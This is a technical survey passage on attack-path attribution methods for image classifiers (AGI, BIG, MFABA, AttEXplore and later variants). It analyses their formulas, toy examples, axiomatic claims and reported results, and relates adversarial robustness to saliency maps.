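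$$-\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial x_i}\cdot\left(-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial x_i}\right)\right) = \eta\left|\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial x_i}\right| \;\geq\; 0$$

Every step adds the absolute value of the gradient, so no attribution can be negative. For a two-class model, AGI is the sum of the saliency maps along the attack path, multiplied by the step size.

The positive value for $b$ is correct for AGI's comparison of $b = 1$ with $b = 1.4$, because the lower value kept the probability up. IG instead compares $b = 1$ with $b = 0$, and relative to zero, $b$ lowered the probability. AGI's positive attribution therefore means that the class is supported by $b$ not being larger, rather than by the presence of $b$.

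With more than two classes, AGI can give negative values, because the gradient of one false class need not be the opposite of $\nabla f_y$. For example, brightening a pixel might raise the probabilities of both "koala" and "polecat" at the expense of "toilet tissue". An attack towards "polecat" then brightens the pixel, which also raises the probability of "koala", so the pixel gets a negative attribution for telling a koala from a polecat.

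The sum over all false classes can also be negative. For example, a pixel might have a slope of +0.2 for $y$, −0.5 for one false class and +0.1 for each of three others. These invented slopes add up to zero, as the identity requires. On the first step, the attack towards the class with slope −0.5 darkens the pixel and adds $0.2\eta$ to its attribution. The other three attacks brighten the pixel and each subtract $0.2\eta$. The total is $-0.4\eta$, even though brightening the pixel makes $y$ more likely and the false classes together less likely.

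The sign function causes this. If each attack moved by $\eta$ times the raw gradient, the first-step total over all false classes would, by the identity, be $\eta(\partial f_y/\partial x_i)^2$, which cannot be negative. With signed steps, every false class contributes an amount of the same size, however strongly its probability responds to the pixel. The first-step total is therefore $\eta\,|\partial f_y/\partial x_i|\,(n_+ - n_-)$, where $n_+$ is the number of false classes that contribute positively and $n_-$ is the number that contribute negatively.

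Before drawing a heatmap, Pan and colleagues raise every attribution below the 80th percentile to that level. The lowest four-fifths of the pixels therefore look the same, and readers would probably not see any negative values. They do the same to the competing methods' maps.

### Boundary-based Integrated Gradients

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG), by Wang and colleagues, uses the attack only to find a starting point, then applies IG along the straight line from that point to the photograph.

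Wang and colleagues start from the geometry of networks built with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of images into many flat-sided regions. Inside each region the network is exactly linear, so its gradient is constant. Integrating along a line therefore means adding up one gradient per region, weighted by the length of the line inside it. A line from a black image crosses many regions far from the photograph, whose gradients may reflect decision boundaries unrelated to the prediction, whereas BIG's line stays close to the photograph. Wang and colleagues also define a simpler method that uses only the gradient at the boundary point, but they consider it too narrow because it describes a single flat piece of a boundary that has many pieces nearby.

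To find the end point, the method runs PGD at several perturbation sizes, followed by two other attacks: CW, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and AutoPGD. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, PGD alone found examples at an average distance of 0.412 from the original. Adding CW reduced this to 0.120, so baselines from PGD alone would have been more than three times as far away on average. On ImageNet, CW made almost no difference (0.549 against 0.548), and the full search found an adversarial example for only 72.1% of images with an ordinarily trained ResNet50. When no attack succeeds, the software returns the last point that PGD reached, so for more than a quarter of the images, the network still put the supposed boundary point in the original class.

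In the two-input example, the boundary is the line $2a = b$, and the nearest point on it is $(0.6, 1.2)$. The probability rises by 0.231 from that point to the input. BIG attributes 0.185 of this to $a$ and 0.046 to $b$, a ratio of four to one, compared with two to one for AGI. Both methods calculate a feature's credit as its slope times its movement. AGI's signed steps move both features equally, so the credit is proportional to the size of the slope. The shortest route to the boundary moves $a$ twice as far as $b$, and $a$ also has twice the slope, so it gets four times the credit. The attribution of $b$ is again positive. For any linear score with two classes, BIG's attributions are proportional to the squares of the weights.

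Pan and colleagues also tried replacing AGI's curve with a straight line between the same two end points, and the attributions in their example became scattered instead of concentrating on the object. Wang and colleagues prefer the line because a PGD path is usually very crooked, and they report that BIG's maps agree better than AGI's with the boxes people drew around the objects. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the path, because the two methods also differ in their end points and in the output they explain.

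### MFABA

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, follow the attack's path, as AGI does, but reduce the error that comes from using only the slope at the start of each step. The name stands for More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution. The attack is untargeted, so it climbs the loss $L$ for the correct class. Over one small step $\Delta = x^{k+1} - x^k$, a second-order expansion gives

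$$L(x^{k+1}) \approx L(x^k) + \nabla L(x^k)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. For an image with 150,528 values, $H$ would have more than 22 billion entries. But $H\Delta$ is approximately the change in the gradient over the step, $\nabla L(x^{k+1}) - \nabla L(x^k)$, and the attack computes both of these gradients anyway. Substituting this and adding up the steps gives the attribution

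$$\mathrm{MFABA}_i = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial L(x^k)}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial L(x^{k+1})}{\partial x_i}\right)\left(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\right)$$

This is the trapezoid rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each step. When applied to $p$ in the two-input example, with the direction reversed to match AGI, it gives 0.185 to $a$ and 0.092 to $b$. The sum of 0.277 is 1.2% short of the true change, compared with 6.7% for AGI on the same path.

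Zhu and colleagues measured the same kind of mismatch on real networks, comparing MFABA with a version that uses only the starting slope, as AGI does. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier, the error fell from 0.261 to 0.012, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it fell from 0.102 to 0.042. Their paper defines the error as the ratio of the summed attributions to the true change. A perfect result would then equal 1, so the reported figures are presumably distances from 1. The value 0.01165 appears for two different pairs of network and dataset, which may be a copying mistake.

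MFABA stops as soon as the predicted class changes, usually after 3 to 10 steps, and its experiments allowed at most 50. Zhu and colleagues avoid targeted attacks because the chosen class may lie behind another class, in which case the attack misses the nearest boundary. One short attack also takes far less computation than AGI's twenty attacks. The "Smooth" version of MFABA takes signed-gradient steps, while the "Sharp" version divides the gradient by its length, which keeps the proportions between pixels and gives BIG's ratio of four to one in the two-input example.

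They also object to BIG's straight line. Some images on the line may have a lower loss than the photograph itself, so the network is more confident there, and they argue that gradients from these images spoil the map. Their evidence is a set of heatmaps drawn with and without these images. They don't discuss that leaving the images out means the attributions no longer have to add up to the difference between the line's ends.

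A second objection is that BIG explains the class score before the softmax, which can rise even when an attack succeeds. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an attack changes the scores of three classes from 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55 to 0.50, 0.65 and 0.60. The third class no longer has the highest score, but its own score has risen by 0.05, so its attributions add up to −0.05. Its softmax probability falls, as expected, from 0.356 to 0.338, so Zhu and colleagues use the softmax output instead.

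The minus sign disappears almost completely in the smooth version of MFABA, however many classes there are. This too is a derivation from the formula and not a result that Zhu and colleagues report. Write $g_k$ for the slope of the loss for one feature at step $k$, and $s_k$ for its sign. The feature moves by $\eta s_k$, and rearranging the sum gives

$$\mathrm{MFABA}_i = \frac{\eta}{2}\left[\,|g_0| + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\big(|g_k| + s_{k-1}\,g_k\big) + s_{n-1}\,g_n\right]$$

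Only the final term can be negative, because $s_{k-1}g_k$ is at least $-|g_k|$, which keeps every term in the middle sum from falling below zero. A feature therefore gets a negative attribution only if its slope has reversed at the last image and the final term outweighs the total of its earlier terms. Explaining the probability instead of the loss flips every sign, so the signs remain just as uniform. With many classes, AGI produces negative values because the gradient it follows differs from the gradient it uses to assign attribution. In an untargeted attack on the class being explained, these two gradients are the same.

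| | AGI | BIG | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| End point | an image in a chosen false class, one for each class sampled | the closest adversarial example that several attacks find | the first image on the attack's path in any other class |
| Path | signed-gradient steps towards the false class | straight line from the end point to the photograph | signed or length-normalised steps up the loss |
| Stopping rule | top class is the chosen one, or 20 steps | up to 100 steps per attack; PGD's last point if all fail | class changes, or 50 steps |
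| Output explained | probability | score before the softmax | softmax output |
| Slope used for each step | at the start | average of both ends, on 20 points | average of both ends |
| Two-input example, $a$ and $b$ | 0.175 and 0.087 | 0.185 and 0.046 | 0.185 and 0.092 |

The last row gives attributions for $p$ in all three columns so that the numbers are comparable. BIG gives 0.8 and 0.2 for the score $2a - b$, which is closer to what it uses in practice.

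### Do the axioms still hold?

All three papers appeal to the axioms behind IG. Pan and colleagues argue that AGI satisfies sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness because it integrates along a path. Zhu and colleagues claim sensitivity and implementation invariance for MFABA, and Wang and colleagues say that BIG satisfies every axiom IG does. But Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind paths that an analyst fixes in advance. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) makes this explicit by defining a path as a function of the input and the baseline alone. In AGI, BIG and MFABA, the network being explained also determines the path or its end point.

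Completeness still holds, because the contributions along any reasonably smooth path add up to the difference in output between its ends, however the path was produced. This follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals, which Lundstrom and colleagues cite for this purpose. The guarantee applies to the exact integral, which a handful of large steps only approximates.

Implementation invariance also mostly holds. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, so an attack takes the same steps through both if it makes the same random choices. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) claim this property for adaptive path methods, whose path depends on the model. BIG satisfies it only in a restricted sense, because two networks with identical probabilities can get different maps. Adding the same quantity to every class score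 before the softmax leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradients of the scores if that quantity varies with the image.

The papers claim too much about sensitivity, the rule that if only one feature differs between the baseline and the input and the output changes, that feature must get credit. Zhu and colleagues prove that the attributions add up to a non-zero number, which shows only that some feature gets credit. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, completeness guarantees sensitivity only on monotone paths, where no feature reverses direction. Suppose $f = a(1 - b)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0)$. Only $a$ differs, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the path first raises $b$ to 1, then raises $a$ to 1, and then lowers $b$ back to 0. While $a$ moves, $b$ equals 1 and the output stays at 0, so $a$ gets no credit. The output rises only while $b$ returns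 to 0, so $b$ gets the full 1. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still makes the mistaken claim that an arbitrary path preserves every axiom except possibly symmetry.

Not every path that depends on the model has this defect. Kapishnikov and colleagues' own method, Guided IG, moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step, and always towards their final values, so no pixel reverses direction. BIG follows a straight line, so its pixels never reverse either. AGI and MFABA, however, can raise a pixel's value in one step and lower it in another. The failure is mostly theoretical for photographs, because it occurs only when an attack ends with exactly one pixel changed. The guarantee is also of little use for photographs, since the axiom doesn't apply when an attack has changed every pixel.

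Symmetry requires interchangeable features to get equal credit when their values are equal in both the input and the baseline. AGI normally satisfies this, although Wang and colleagues say it should fail because its path is curved. If every class probability treats two features alike and the features start out equal, their gradients are equal and the signed steps move them by the same amount. They therefore stay equal along the whole path and get the same attribution. Wang and colleagues' example uses $f = \min(x, y)$ and a path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ and then to $(1, 1)$, which breaks symmetry by giving all the credit to $y$, but AGI would normally not take that path. Exceptions can arise at kinks, such as the points where $x = y$ in this example, where the software's convention determines which feature gets the gradient.

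Unlike AGI, BIG can treat symmetric features unequally. Suppose a classifier's prediction changes when either of two features reaches 1, and the input is $(0, 0)$. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are tied as the nearest points on the boundary. The search returns one of them, and the feature that differs there receives all the attribution. This doesn't strictly violate the symmetry axiom, because the two features have different values in the baseline. But the baseline comes from BIG's own search, so a user who supplies a symmetric classifier and a symmetric input can still get a lopsided map.

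All three methods violate linearity, which requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. For example, if two binary classifiers respond to a feature with equal and opposite slopes, the average of their outputs doesn't depend on that feature, so AGI gives it zero attribution in the averaged model. But AGI gives the feature a positive attribution in each model separately, so the average of those attributions is positive. IG with a fixed baseline satisfies linearity because it integrates along the same line for every model. Pan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues never claim linearity, but Wang and colleagues imply it by stating that BIG keeps all of IG's axioms.

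The strongest argument for the path formula assumes linearity. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a fixed path, a short list of axioms that includes linearity allows only one way to divide the credit along it, and concludes that the remaining question is which path to use. Researchers have proposed many answers. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* lists five constructions besides AGI's, including one that averages over random paths and one that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep the images along the path realistic.

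## Why did later methods borrow attacks that transfer between models?

AGI, BIG and MFABA run their attacks only on the network they explain, so any quirk in that network's decision boundary can affect the map. *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a weakness. Training images mostly lie far from the boundary, so training does little to determine its exact position, and in places the boundary may happen to pass close to a photograph. An attack searches for an easy way across, so it is likely to cross at one of these places, and the pixels it changes may then have little to do with the object.

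AGI's targeted attacks may also pass through other classes before reaching the chosen one. AGI keeps collecting gradients in all of these classes, which Zhu and colleagues think biases the map and wastes computation. MFABA avoids targeted attacks for this reason.

Their remedy comes from transferable attacks. An attacker who cannot inspect a network has to compute adversarial examples on a substitute and hope that they also fool the target. Ordinary attacks often fail at this because they exploit weaknesses that only the substitute has. Transferable attacks are designed to avoid these weaknesses, for example by averaging the gradient over altered copies of the image. If the resulting example crosses the boundaries of many networks, it has presumably changed features that they all use. AttEXplore borrows the averaging, but it runs only the network it explains and needs that network's gradients.

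### How AttEXplore works

AttEXplore alters images with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength, and the inverse transform (IDCT) turns the coefficients back into an image without loss. One step of the method works as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the current image $x^t$ and add random noise to each.
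2. Apply the DCT, multiply every coefficient by a random number centred on 1, and transform back.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at each copy and average the $N$ gradients.
4. Move $x^t$ by a signed-gradient step of size $\eta$, using the average gradient.
5. Multiply each pixel's movement by its average gradient, and add the product to that pixel's attribution.

In symbols, with noise $n_j$ and multipliers $m_j$ for copy $j$,

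$$x^t_{(j)} = \mathrm{IDCT}\Big(\mathrm{DCT}\big(x^t + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{255}\, n_j\big)\odot m_j\Big), \qquad g^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\partial L(x^t_{(j)}, y)}{\partial x^t_{(j)}}$$

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t), \qquad A = \sum_t \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t)\odot g^t$$

The default of 20 copies and 10 steps requires 200 gradients per image. Every step adds $\eta|g^t|$, so no attribution can be negative, which is also true of AGI with two classes.

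The paper's settings don't fit its formula well. The formula draws the multipliers from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and Zhu and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 16. Taken literally, that value would make nearly half of the multipliers negative and destroy the picture. They also list a "mask control parameter" of 0.5 that isn't in the formula, so their software probably uses a much narrower range of multipliers.

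To see what averaging does, suppose an image has one pixel, $x$, and the loss is $L(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, which rises steadily apart from a fine ripple. Its slope is $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, which swings between −4 and 6, so an attack that starts where the slope is negative moves in the wrong direction. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to $x$ and averaging the slope over very many noisy copies removes almost all of the ripple's effect and leaves a slope of about 1. With 20 copies, the average is typically off by about 0.8, but it usually has the right sign.

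Averaging also changes what the attributions add up to. Zhu and colleagues' proof expands the loss along the path using the gradient at $x^t$, then replaces that gradient with $g^t$, which is an average over other images. If the method only added noise, the attributions would approximately sum to the change in a smoothed loss, the loss averaged over the noise. When the method also rescales frequencies, even this relation fails, because the formula differentiates with respect to each altered copy rather than $x^t$.

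### Does changing the input amount to changing the network?

Zhu and colleagues claim that AttEXplore does more than smoothing. They call it "model parameter exploration" because they argue that altering the input has the same effect as altering the network's weights. Their example is a linear model, $y = w \cdot x$, with $w = [1, 2]$ and $x = [3, 4]$, which gives $y = 11$. Setting either the first input or the first weight to zero lowers $y$ to 8.

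The outputs agree because a linear model's output depends only on the products $w_i x_i$. But the gradient stays $[1, 2]$ when the first input is set to zero and becomes $[0, 2]$ when the first weight is set to zero. AttEXplore computes attributions from gradients, so one AttEXplore-style step would give the first feature a credit of $\eta$ in the first case and none in the second.

Part of the argument does carry over to deep networks, although Zhu and colleagues don't work it out. The first layer of an image network usually multiplies the image by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a list of constants $b$. The frequency rescaling is also a matrix multiplication, by some matrix $T$, so for a copy with added noise $n$ the first layer computes

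$$W\,T(x + n) + b = (WT)\,x + (b + WTn)$$

The original network therefore gives the altered copy exactly the same output as a modified network, with first-layer weights $WT$ and constants $b + WTn$, would give the unaltered image. Although the outputs match, the gradients don't, because the modified network's gradient contains an extra factor of $T$ that AttEXplore leaves out. Each copy's modified network also differs from the original only in its first layer, whereas separately trained networks differ in every layer. Generally, no single change to the input can reproduce the effect of changing a weight in a later layer for all images.

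Transfer rates give some evidence of whether these modified networks resemble separately trained ones. AttEXplore adapts the earlier Spectrum Simulation Attack (SSA). In *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) computed SSA examples on a small ResNet-18 classifier and tried them on other networks. These examples fooled DenseNet-121 90.9% of the time and the larger ResNet-101 58.3% of the time. They fooled ViT-B only 25.0% of the time. ViT-B is a vision transformer, with a very different design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Modified networks are therefore a reasonable substitute for some other networks but a poor one for others.

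### Swapping in other attacks

AttEXplore++, from December 2024, keeps the rule for accumulating attributions but changes how $g^t$ is computed. Zhu and colleagues tried nine attacks and got their best results with momentum integrated gradients (MIG) and the gradient relevance attack (GRA).

MIG replaces the gradient with IG and combines it with the direction of the previous step:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^t + \frac{\mathrm{IG}(x^t)}{\|\mathrm{IG}(x^t)\|_1}$$

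The first term is the momentum, which keeps a single unusual gradient from changing the path's direction. The division makes the absolute values in each new IG map add up to one, so the attributions no longer sum to the change in the loss. MIG also needs a baseline at every step, which attack-path methods were designed to avoid. The baseline is a black image, as Ren and colleagues point out, so the black-pixel problem returns.

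GRA computes gradients at noisy copies of the current image and adjusts the attack's direction by comparing them with the gradient at the image itself. In Zhu and colleagues' settings, a copy's pixels can differ from the original by up to 64 of the 255 brightness levels. They assign MIG to Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16, and GRA to ResNet-50, VGG16 and MaxViT-T, although the score they report for VGG16 comes from MIG. Someone with a new network would have to test several attacks before choosing one.

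Ren and colleagues' measurements don't support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that attacks which transfer better also explain better. Ren and colleagues compared MIG, GRA, SSA and the structure invariant attack (SIA), each computed on six different networks. Averaged over the targets, MIG transferred worst of the four in all six cases, and SIA transferred best in four. But in Zhu and colleagues' tests, MIG had the highest insertion score (a measure of how quickly the network recognises the image as the top-ranked pixels are restored) on three of five networks, while SIA had the lowest on two. The two groups used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but the order is close to the reverse of what the claim implies. Ren and colleagues suggest that the two goals might diverge because an attack mainly needs the correct sign for each pixel, while an attribution depends on the size of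 the gradient multiplied by the movement.

### Later variants

*Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) criticises long attack paths. It argues that after about two steps the image usually no longer gets its original label, and that gradients from that point on provide no useful information about the image. It calls such images out-of-distribution. The term normally means unlike the training data, but the paper applies it to any image that the network puts in another class, including an ordinary photograph.

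Their method, Local Attribution, takes random samples $\tilde{x}$ close to the photograph, makes one signed attack step from each to a new image $\hat{x}$, and averages the credit:

$$\mathrm{LA}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{x}_i - \tilde{x}_i)\,\frac{\partial L(\tilde{x})}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\right], \qquad |\hat{x}_i - x_i| \le \frac{x_i}{s}$$

With $s = 20$, no pixel's value changes by more than 5%. This limit doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. The attack step alone can change a mid-grey pixel by 0.0125, nearly twice the change that switched the panda's label to gibbon. Because the limit is proportional to the pixel's value, a pixel with value zero can't change and gets no credit. Black pixels therefore get no credit, as before, but if the software shifts the pixel values first, the problem affects some other colour instead. Zhu and colleagues chose the proportional limit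 because it scored better than a constant one.

Local Attribution uses both untargeted and targeted steps. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The gradient of the usual loss weights the three class scores by −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, so the third class has little effect on an untargeted step. A step targeted at the third class gives it a weight of −0.98. Combining the two kinds of step gives unlikely classes more influence on the map.

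In *Iterative Search Attribution for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) extend the search instead of shortening it. They took the idea from diffusion models, which refine an image in many small steps. Their method alternately raises and lowers the loss, and uses a scaling parameter to give more importance to features found in later rounds.

In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) object that AttEXplore treats all frequencies alike. Their version uses a Fourier transform, which is closely related to the DCT, and splits each image's frequencies at the point below which 90% of the image's energy lies, excluding average brightness. It multiplies the low frequencies by $\alpha$ and the high ones by $1 - \alpha$, in addition to the random multipliers.

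Yavari and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as controlling the noise in each band, but in their formula it scales the picture and the noise together, so the ratio between them stays the same. At $\alpha = 0$ the low frequencies largely disappear and mainly edges and texture remain, while at $\alpha = 1$ the copies are blurred. Better maps at low $\alpha$ may therefore come from using gradients from edge-like images rather than from adding noise to the high frequencies. Their reported scores also use the best of 11 values of $\alpha$ for each image, which a user could not pick without running the evaluation.

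ABE is a software toolkit that includes 17 attribution methods, including most of those above. In *ABE*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduce the path methods to one loop in which the user can choose any rule for updating the image. They claim that every such rule preserves completeness. This is approximately true for small steps if the gradient comes from the current image. They list AttEXplore as complete, but its averaged gradient does not come from the current image.

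Zhu and colleagues also claim that the "impossibility theorems", which show that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some tasks, don't apply to attack-based updates. This is correct, because attack-based methods aren't linear. But it doesn't prove their conclusion that these methods beat guessing, because the theorems don't establish how well nonlinear methods perform.

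### Which model does the map describe?

Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "koala" wants to know about that network. In the one-pixel example, the ripple is as much a part of the model as the upward trend. If the network's output depends on the ripple, a faithful map should show the ripple's effect, but averaging removes it.

In *AttEXplore*, Zhu and colleagues agree that attribution should explain the model "under current parameters", which is one reason they alter the inputs and leave the weights alone. This conflicts with their argument that altering the inputs is equivalent to altering the weights, because the gradients would then describe other networks. It is more accurate to say that the method takes its gradients from the original network and explores no others. Its map shows which pixels matter on average across altered versions of the photograph, and these may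 not be the pixels that matter in the photograph itself.

Zhu and colleagues also point to a common test of explanations, which keeps only the top-ranked pixels and checks whether the network still recognises the object. They argue that hiding the other pixels leaves many of the network's parameters inactive, which in effect shifts the decision boundary, so attributions should hold up when the boundary moves. This is a good reason to expect such attributions to score well on these tests, but it doesn't show that they are right for the intact photograph.

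In the AttEXplore++ paper, Zhu and colleagues value the extra attack steps taken after the label has changed because the results then apply beyond one network's decisions. This is nearly the opposite of the reasoning behind Local Attribution. Broader results could help a user look for problems in the training data. For instance, many networks trained on the same pictures might learn to recognise chocolate sauce by the spoon. They are less suitable for finding a fault in one particular network, since averaging may remove the evidence.

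A small change to AttEXplore would answer much of the objection: use the averaged gradient to choose each step, and the network's own gradient at $x^t$ to assign credit. For small steps, the attributions would then sum to the change in the network's actual loss. Zhu and colleagues mention a recomputed gradient as an option in *AttEXplore* but prefer the average, citing AGI's detours through other classes. Those detours justify changing the path, but not the gradient used to assign credit.

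## Why should an attack reveal what a classifier relies on?

An attack looks for the easiest way to change a network's answer, whereas an attribution map should show what the answer depends on. In a linear classifier, the weights determine both. Deep networks are only roughly linear, so using attacks to explain them needs further argument and evidence.

### Linear classifiers

Take a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$. To reach the decision boundary, a perturbation $e$ has to bring the score to zero, so $w \cdot e = -s(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w \cdot e|$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|e\|$, and it reaches this limit only when $e$ is parallel to $w$. The smallest perturbation in Euclidean distance is therefore

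$$e^* = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad \|e^*\| = \frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|}$$

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness as this distance. The weights are also the gradient of the score, so the perturbation is a multiple of the gradient, and how much each pixel changes shows its relative importance.

Under a per-pixel limit of $\varepsilon$, the best attack is a signed-gradient step, which succeeds once $\varepsilon$ reaches $|s(x)|/\sum_i |w_i|$. This step reveals only the sign of each weight, so methods that use it, such as AGI, must get the size of each attribution from the gradient.

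Suppose there are two pixels with weights 3 and 1, and the score is 2:

| What the attack keeps small | Movement of the pixels | Credit (slope times movement) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | −0.6 and −0.2 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| Largest change to any pixel | −0.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Sum of the changes | −0.67 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

All three attacks give the first pixel more credit, and the credits always add up to 2. But the first pixel's share ranges from 75% to 100%, depending only on how the analyst measures the size of a perturbation.

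### Why this class and not another?

With many classes, the network chooses the class with the highest score, and an attack succeeds when another class overtakes it. Let $s_y$ be the score of the predicted class and $s_j$ the score of a rival. If all the scores are linear as far as the boundary, Etmann and colleagues show that the distance to it is

$$\rho(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{s_y(x) - s_j(x)}{\|\nabla s_y(x) - \nabla s_j(x)\|}$$

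The smallest perturbation follows the difference between two gradients, so it leaves unchanged any pixel that raises both scores equally. Etmann and colleagues explain that $\nabla s_y$ shows what makes the image belong to its class, while the difference shows what distinguishes it from the closest rival class. They prefer the difference because the decision depends only on differences between scores. Real networks are rarely linear all the way to the boundary, but on 1,000 validation images each from ImageNet and MNIST (handwritten digits), the distances from this formula correlated closely with those from a strong attack. This result supports the formula for distances but doesn't test whether its direction is right.

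An explanation of this kind is contrastive, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as explaining why the network predicted P rather than Q. A fixed list of classes makes this question precise, because every other class is a possible Q and the attack can check when the network's prediction has changed to Q. In Pan and colleagues' example, whether the tree trunk matters depends on Q. AGI highlights the trunk when "koala" is contrasted with "polecat", but not when it is contrasted with "toilet tissue".

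AGI attributes the probability of the predicted class instead of a difference between scores, but the softmax brings the contrast in. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla f_y = f_y \sum_{c \neq y} f_c\,\big(\nabla s_y - \nabla s_c\big)$$

Each contrast is weighted in proportion to the rival's current probability. If "polecat" has a probability of 0.001 at the photograph, its contrast with "koala" adds almost nothing to the gradient there. At the boundary, where "koala" and "polecat" each have a probability of about one half, the gradient is about a quarter of $\nabla s_{\text{koala}} - \nabla s_{\text{polecat}}$. The weights add up to $f_y(1 - f_y)$, which is 0.0099 when the network is 99% sure and 0.25 at the boundary. If the score gradients stay about the same size, an attack step near the boundary therefore contributes about 25 times as much to the attribution as the first step. AGI's maps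 for confident predictions thus mostly describe images that the attack has already changed substantially.

### Gradients near the boundary

The decision boundary is close to most photographs. For an ordinary ResNet50 on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues' search found an average distance equivalent to changing each input value by about a third of one brightness level. Apart from any wasted movement, a short attack therefore changes the photograph only in ways that affect the network's decision.

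Wang and colleagues argue that gradients near the boundary describe the decision better than the gradient at the photograph. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions. If the nearest piece of the boundary lies outside the photograph's own region, the saliency map may describe the extension of some other piece, which the network doesn't use at that point. As evidence, they note that many-step attacks usually beat one-step attacks, which would not happen if the first gradient already pointed in the right direction.

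They also prove a bound. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, then the gradient at the photograph $x$ and the gradient at the nearest boundary point $x'$ satisfy

$$\|\nabla s_y(x') - \nabla s_y(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x' - x\|$$

The boundary lies where two classes' scores are equal, so its normal, the direction perpendicular to it, is the difference between the gradients of those scores, as in Etmann and colleagues' formula. Wang and colleagues call $\nabla s_y(x')$ the normal, which isn't generally correct with more than two classes. The bound still holds, but it only limits how much one class's gradient changes on the way to the boundary.

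Their experiments compare an ordinary ResNet50 with versions trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. On 1,500 ImageNet pictures, the average distance between the gradient at the photograph and the gradient at the boundary point was 8.48 for the ordinary network and 0.41 for a network trained against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 3. The distance between ordinary IG and BIG fell from 17.07 to 0.69. So in the robust network, gradient methods that need little computation give nearly the same maps as methods that search for the boundary. Part of the fall may reflect scale, because the measure is the plain distance between two maps. Robust networks tend to have smaller gradients, which lie closer together even if they point in different directions.

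Wang and colleagues then measured how much of each map's positive attribution fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object:

| Method | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the photograph | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the boundary point | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| IG | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| AGI | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| BIG | 0.54 | 0.74 |

BIG scores higher than the other methods here, although averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph reached 0.55 on the ordinary network. But the gradient at the boundary point alone does no better than the gradient at the photograph, which is surprising if boundary gradients describe the decision better. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that one piece of the boundary is not enough. BIG's advantage could instead come from multiplying the gradient by each pixel's movement, a step that neither plain gradient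 includes. The network matters more than the method, since the plain gradient of the robust network scores higher than BIG on the ordinary one.

BIG's largest lead was on a different measure, the share of attribution inside the box that is positive. On the ordinary network, BIG scored 0.87 and the gradient scored 0.50. This is weak evidence, because for a two-class linear score every attribution from BIG is positive, whatever the picture shows. On the robust network, which is probably more linear, BIG's share rose to 0.92 and AGI's to 0.88. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that the choice of reference point may explain BIG's lead.

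The correlations across images better support Wang and colleagues' argument. In the ordinary network, more of the map tended to fall inside the box when the photograph's gradient was closer to the boundary gradient, with a correlation of 0.46. But they also found that many boxes left out relevant objects or were too large.

### Why do robust networks have clearer maps?

Etmann and colleagues explain the clearer maps of robust networks with a measure they call alignment, which compares an image with its own saliency map:

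$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla s_y(x)|}{\|\nabla s_y(x)\|}$$

For a two-class linear classifier with no constant term, alignment equals the image's distance from the decision boundary. An image can be far from the boundary only if the classifier's weights resemble it, so the saliency map must resemble it too.

To test this on deep networks, they fine-tuned ResNet50 on ImageNet with a penalty on large gradients, at several strengths. The networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. But within any one ImageNet network, an image's robustness had no visible correlation with its alignment. A clear map therefore doesn't show that the image is far from the boundary.

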